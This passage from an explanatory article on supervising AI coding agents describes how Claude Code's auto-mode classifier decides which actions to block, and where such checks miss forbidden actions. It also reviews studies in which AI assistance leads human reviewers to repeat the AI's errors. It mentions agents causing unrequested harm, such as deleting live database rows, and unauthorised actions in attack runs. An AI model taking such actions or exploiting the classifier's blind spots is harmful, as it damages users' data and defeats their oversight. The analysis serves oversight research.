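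A supervisor who relies on the statement also relies on the software that writes it. In a separate test, that software detected 95% of the violations visible in a single action but 86% of those that depended on earlier actions. A clear statement could make a missed violation look safe. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

The software can also block actions without asking anyone. Across two agents, this reduced the number of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised action from 110 of 240 to 13. The number of legitimate runs completed fell from 214 of 240 to 206.

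### What Claude Code checks automatically

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval requests with an automatic check. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. Edits inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a second model called the classifier, unless one of the user's narrow rules allows them.

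In the design Anthropic described, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. However, the classifier's input may not show where a detail came from. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the input doesn't show whether the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs or guessed it. Anthropic has since added some context. For example, the classifier now receives information about the state of the project before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved code.

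The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second allowed nearly all of these. But it also allowed some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate on real cases of overreach from 6.6% to 17%.

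By default, the classifier blocks actions that:

- destroy data irreversibly or send it outside the company;
- weaken security or monitoring;
- use code or credentials that the agent has no reason to trust;
- skip a review or interfere with other people's work.

A specific request can override many of these blocks. Anthropic explains that "clean up the repo" does not authorise the agent to overwrite a project's history, but "force-push this branch" does. A few blocks, such as the one on sending secrets outside, apply whatever the user says. The rules also change. An earlier description listed uploading code directly to a project's main branch as blocked, but the current default allows it. A supervisor who learned the old rule could wrongly assume that the check still blocks such uploads.

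When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or when the user's own "ask" rule applies. If no user is present, the program stops after repeated blocks. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code does not allow the action.

Independent tests suggest that the user's request matters as much as the classifier. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checks in three products. Most of the forbidden actions that the checks missed broke a restriction the request had not stated, for example that the agent should delete only the user's own files. When the researchers added the restriction to the request, the checks missed fewer forbidden actions and blocked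 fewer permitted ones. Stronger models did not consistently help. A supervisor may therefore gain more from taking a minute to state what the agent may act on than from approving its commands one by one.

### Did auto mode reduce harm in real sessions?

In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, serious unrequested harm was less common with auto mode (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and Anthropic counted scores of 7 or more as serious, meaning damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Harm was less common with auto mode at every level of severity. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

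The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose manual and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, including 63 seriously harmful ones, and the safety systems flag all of the harmful ones. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked commands also trigger a flag, the share is 2.4%. The published percentages could therefore arise even if auto mode prevented no harm. If the safety systems flagged fewer harmless sessions in auto mode, the comparison would understate its benefit.

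Users chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Those who approved actions by hand may have been working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. Or they may have been more careful, which would make manual approval look better than it is for most users. Random assignment would address this bias, and counting harm across all sessions would address the problem with flagging.

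The grading may also make auto mode look safer than it is. If the grader overlooks the same dangers as the classifier, the results will omit harm that the classifier lets through. People could grade a random sample of sessions from both modes to test for this. As it stands, the comparison is consistent with the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

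### AI help that makes people repeat the AI's errors

A company can use AI to make each of a supervisor's decisions easier rather than to replace them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people who get such help can still correct the AI. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether a model was lying, whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a factual claim was true. For each question, they took the most common answer from three people.

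In one form of help, people saw up to three possible answers from the AI in random order, each with a short argument. In the other, the AI split the question into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

| | No help | Choice of answers | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Unsafe plans judged correctly | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

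Overall accuracy barely changed. But when people had a choice of answers, their accuracy on the questions that the AI got wrong by itself fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When a different model helped by splitting the question, their accuracy on the questions that this model got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

The loss barely shows in overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. Out of 1,000 questions, the AI that offered a choice of answers would get about 653 right and 347 wrong. With its help, people would correctly answer about 48 more of the questions it got right and about 56 fewer of those it got wrong, a net loss of about eight. A company that measured only overall accuracy would hardly notice that its supervisors were correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

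In the questions about lying, when the AI preferred a wrong answer but also listed a right one, only 11% of people who chose from the list picked the right one. The display didn't show which answer the AI preferred, so people weren't simply following its ranking. The argument for the wrong answer may have been persuasive, or the question may have misled the person and the AI in the same way.

Accuracy on the AI's errors fell by about 15 points with two forms of help from two models, which makes a chance result unlikely. But the researchers collected the groups' answers in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall. They also identified the AI's errors from the answers it gave when working alone, which may differ from the suggestions people saw. And the participants answered questions rather than supervising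 an agent for hours.

Shi and colleagues suggest giving people evidence without the AI's verdict, which led to more appropriate reliance in earlier research. The consequence statement in the invoice example does this by describing where the file came from and leaving the user to decide whether to send it.

### Fewer decisions, but harder ones

Critics of automatic checks can object that they shift complacency from the agent to the check. A supervisor who has watched a check handle hundreds of commands has the same reason to stop looking as one who has watched a reliable agent. The resulting loss of protection depends on how many harmful actions the supervisor was catching before. Suppose the check stops 89% of harmful actions, and its misses are unrelated to the supervisor's. A careful supervisor who catches 80% would raise the total to about 98%, so it would fall by about nine points if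 they stopped looking. One who catches only 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, would raise it to about 91%, so it would fall by only about two. Complacency about the check therefore reduces protection most among the most careful supervisors, the people a company would want watching a live database.

The critics can also point out that automation leaves people with the cases they are worst at. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues selected questions on which an AI was least confident in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. People working alone answered 28.4% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the AI. When the AI suggested two answers, people got 38.3% right, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions.

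A question that is hard for an AI isn't always hard for the supervisor. For example, a user knows whether job abc123 is theirs, but a classifier that never received the list of jobs can't tell. It therefore makes sense to refer decisions to people when they have the relevant knowledge or when a mistake would be serious. The AI's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which decisions to refer. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and assistance for choosing between the human's answer and the AI's. On average, the result was 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

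The reply to both objections is that people do better with fewer, more important decisions. Suppose an automatic check flags 9 of 10 harmful actions and 50 of 990 harmless ones, and refers only those to the supervisor. The supervisor then judges 59 requests instead of 1,000, and 15% of them are harmful instead of 1%. With an hour to review them, the supervisor has about a minute for each request instead of less than four seconds. The extra time should help, and the higher share of harmful requests should weaken the prevalence effect.

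The evidence for this reply is incomplete. Fewer requests did not improve decisions in Yan's experiment, though its simulated day was short. The supervisor's role also changes, because they now review only the actions that the check flags. Blocking all 59 flagged actions would stop nine of the ten harmful ones, but it would also block the harmless ones. A supervisor can let the harmless actions through, but if they wrongly allow one in five of the flagged harmful actions, they stop only about seven of the ten. The check does not flag the tenth harmful action, so even an attentive supervisor never sees it.

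The supervisor would have a chance of catching that action only if they reviewed a sample of the actions the check allows. Planting errors in the sample would show whether they still read it.
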